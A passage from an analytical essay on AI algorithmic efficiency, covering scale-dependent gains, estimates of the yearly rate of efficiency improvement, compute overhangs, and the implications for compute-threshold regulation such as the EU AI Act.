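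Three years of recent progress amounts to a thousandfold increase in effective compute. That is a large jump, but a much slower change than a training run that changes everything in a week. Davidson and Houlden don't model a new paradigm like Byrnes's, and they say one could produce a faster change. Reaching their limit would also be unprecedented, since the largest gain they found in past data was a hundredfold reduction over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2.

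### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to doubt that past progress would have continued on fixed hardware. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, one at a time and together, to measure their effects. Everything they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times more efficient in total at that size. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

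They attribute most of the missing gain to the switch to transformers and a correction to how companies divide compute between a larger network and more text. Both changes become more valuable as compute grows. Together, these changes make up 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their experiments stop at networks of about 29 million parameters, so the figure depends on extrapolating far beyond that size.

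Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites projections by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient from 2017 to 2025 for companies that kept increasing their compute. In these projections, the gain was only 155-fold for someone who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and nearly all of it came from adopting the transformer.

This weakens the case for a software explosion on fixed hardware, because much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from one old idea that helped more at larger scales. It also counts somewhat against Byrnes, who expects the largest gain in small-scale training, where researchers have found the least. But his method wouldn't be a variant of a transformer, so the record of transformers is only weak evidence about it.

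But scale-dependent gains could also make a jump larger. Forethought suggests that if nobody had invented the transformer and companies had kept scaling up LSTMs until 2026, its discovery might then have brought a gain of about 1,000-fold at once, and that even a badly built version would have been an obvious improvement. A compute overhang builds up while companies scale an inferior method, so the later someone finds the better one, the bigger its effect.

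### How fast the gap is closing anyway

A thousandfold gap would bring a sudden jump only if a new method closed it faster than ordinary progress does. If ordinary progress multiplies efficiency by a steady factor *g* each year, it closes the gap in log(1,000) ÷ log(*g*) years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Whose figure | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Byrnes, for learning algorithms alone since 2018 | 26 |
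| 3-fold | Epoch AI, from compute needs that halve every 8 months | 6.3 |
| 4-fold | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a guess from 2025 | 5.0 |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI, a later and higher estimate | 3.9 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, the highest of its estimates | 1.7 |

The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls. The median trend in the same data is 16-fold per year, and the paper forecasts about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Matching an ability is easier than reaching it first, because a later model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, whose training compute isn't counted in the later model's total, and the later model's developers may have prepared it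 for the benchmarks. So 60-fold is a poor guide to how fast the leading companies are approaching the efficiency of a brain.

The lower rates may include gains that don't come from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for a large part of this progress, although he relies on experience and presents no detailed evidence.

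Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and by 2026 Karpathy's program nanochat could do it for $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving came from hardware (6-fold), better data (8-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold) and fitting the program to the chips (2.5-fold). He says he hasn't checked the split in detail. By his estimate, learning algorithms improved by less than a third a year.

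He sees this as support for a sudden jump, because if researchers approach a method's limits soon after they start using it, they should do the same with a brain-like method. But in Go, KataGo made training fifty times more efficient after AlphaZero had already reached superhuman strength. Training for image recognition also became 44 times more efficient in the seven years after AlexNet. We can't infer from slow progress in language models how much easy improvement the first version of another method would leave.

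The table shows that if a threefold yearly gain continues and really brings learning closer to the brain's efficiency, six years of ordinary work would close a gap that a breakthrough today could close at once. But if most of that gain comes from data and scale, the gap in the learning algorithm itself may have hardly narrowed.

### Rules based on training compute

Some governments regulate AI partly by how much compute a developer uses to train it. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. A proposed international agreement to prevent superintelligence would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as Cotra's estimate for one human lifetime.

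If Byrnes is right, such rules would miss the most dangerous systems. A run of 2 × 10²² FLOP is 1/500 of the European threshold and 1/50 of the proposed cap. He expects that tens of thousands of people and groups could afford one, and he thinks it nearly hopeless to regulate researchers who publish papers on small experimental models. A lower limit wouldn't help much, because it would cover a lot of harmless computing. He therefore wants safety research on brain-like AI to happen before the method looks important. He also thinks campaigns against language models may help the researchers he worries about, who can present their work as a safer alternative.

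Compute rules would still be useful if Greenblatt is right. If the first dangerous system needs a huge cluster, it would exceed a compute threshold, and regulators could act before the method spreads to cheaper hardware. How long they would have depends on the rates in the table. At a threefold yearly gain, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ in a little over six years. At a 60-fold yearly gain, it would take 20 months, so a fixed legal threshold could be out of date before officials learned to enforce it.

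Davidson and Houlden's scenario poses another difficulty for regulators, because capability rises while hardware stays the same. A rule based on the size of a single training run would apply in the same way even if automated researchers made each run of that size ten or a hundred times more effective within months. Regulators would have to monitor how companies use AI inside their own laboratories, or keep testing what the models can do.

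If most efficiency gains appear only at scale, a cap on compute would work better than its proposers assumed, and there would be less need to police research on algorithms. The proposed agreement would restrict that research too, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Forethought points out that this rate partly reflects the growth in compute that the cap would stop. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take nearly 11 years, and longer without another invention as important as the transformer.

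The same reasoning counts against the opposite policy, which lets compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. *AI 2040* proposes this, and would allow training runs to grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. More compute would make good algorithms easier to notice, since even a clumsy version of one would clearly beat the old method at that scale. It would also mean more hardware that a better method could use as soon as someone found it.
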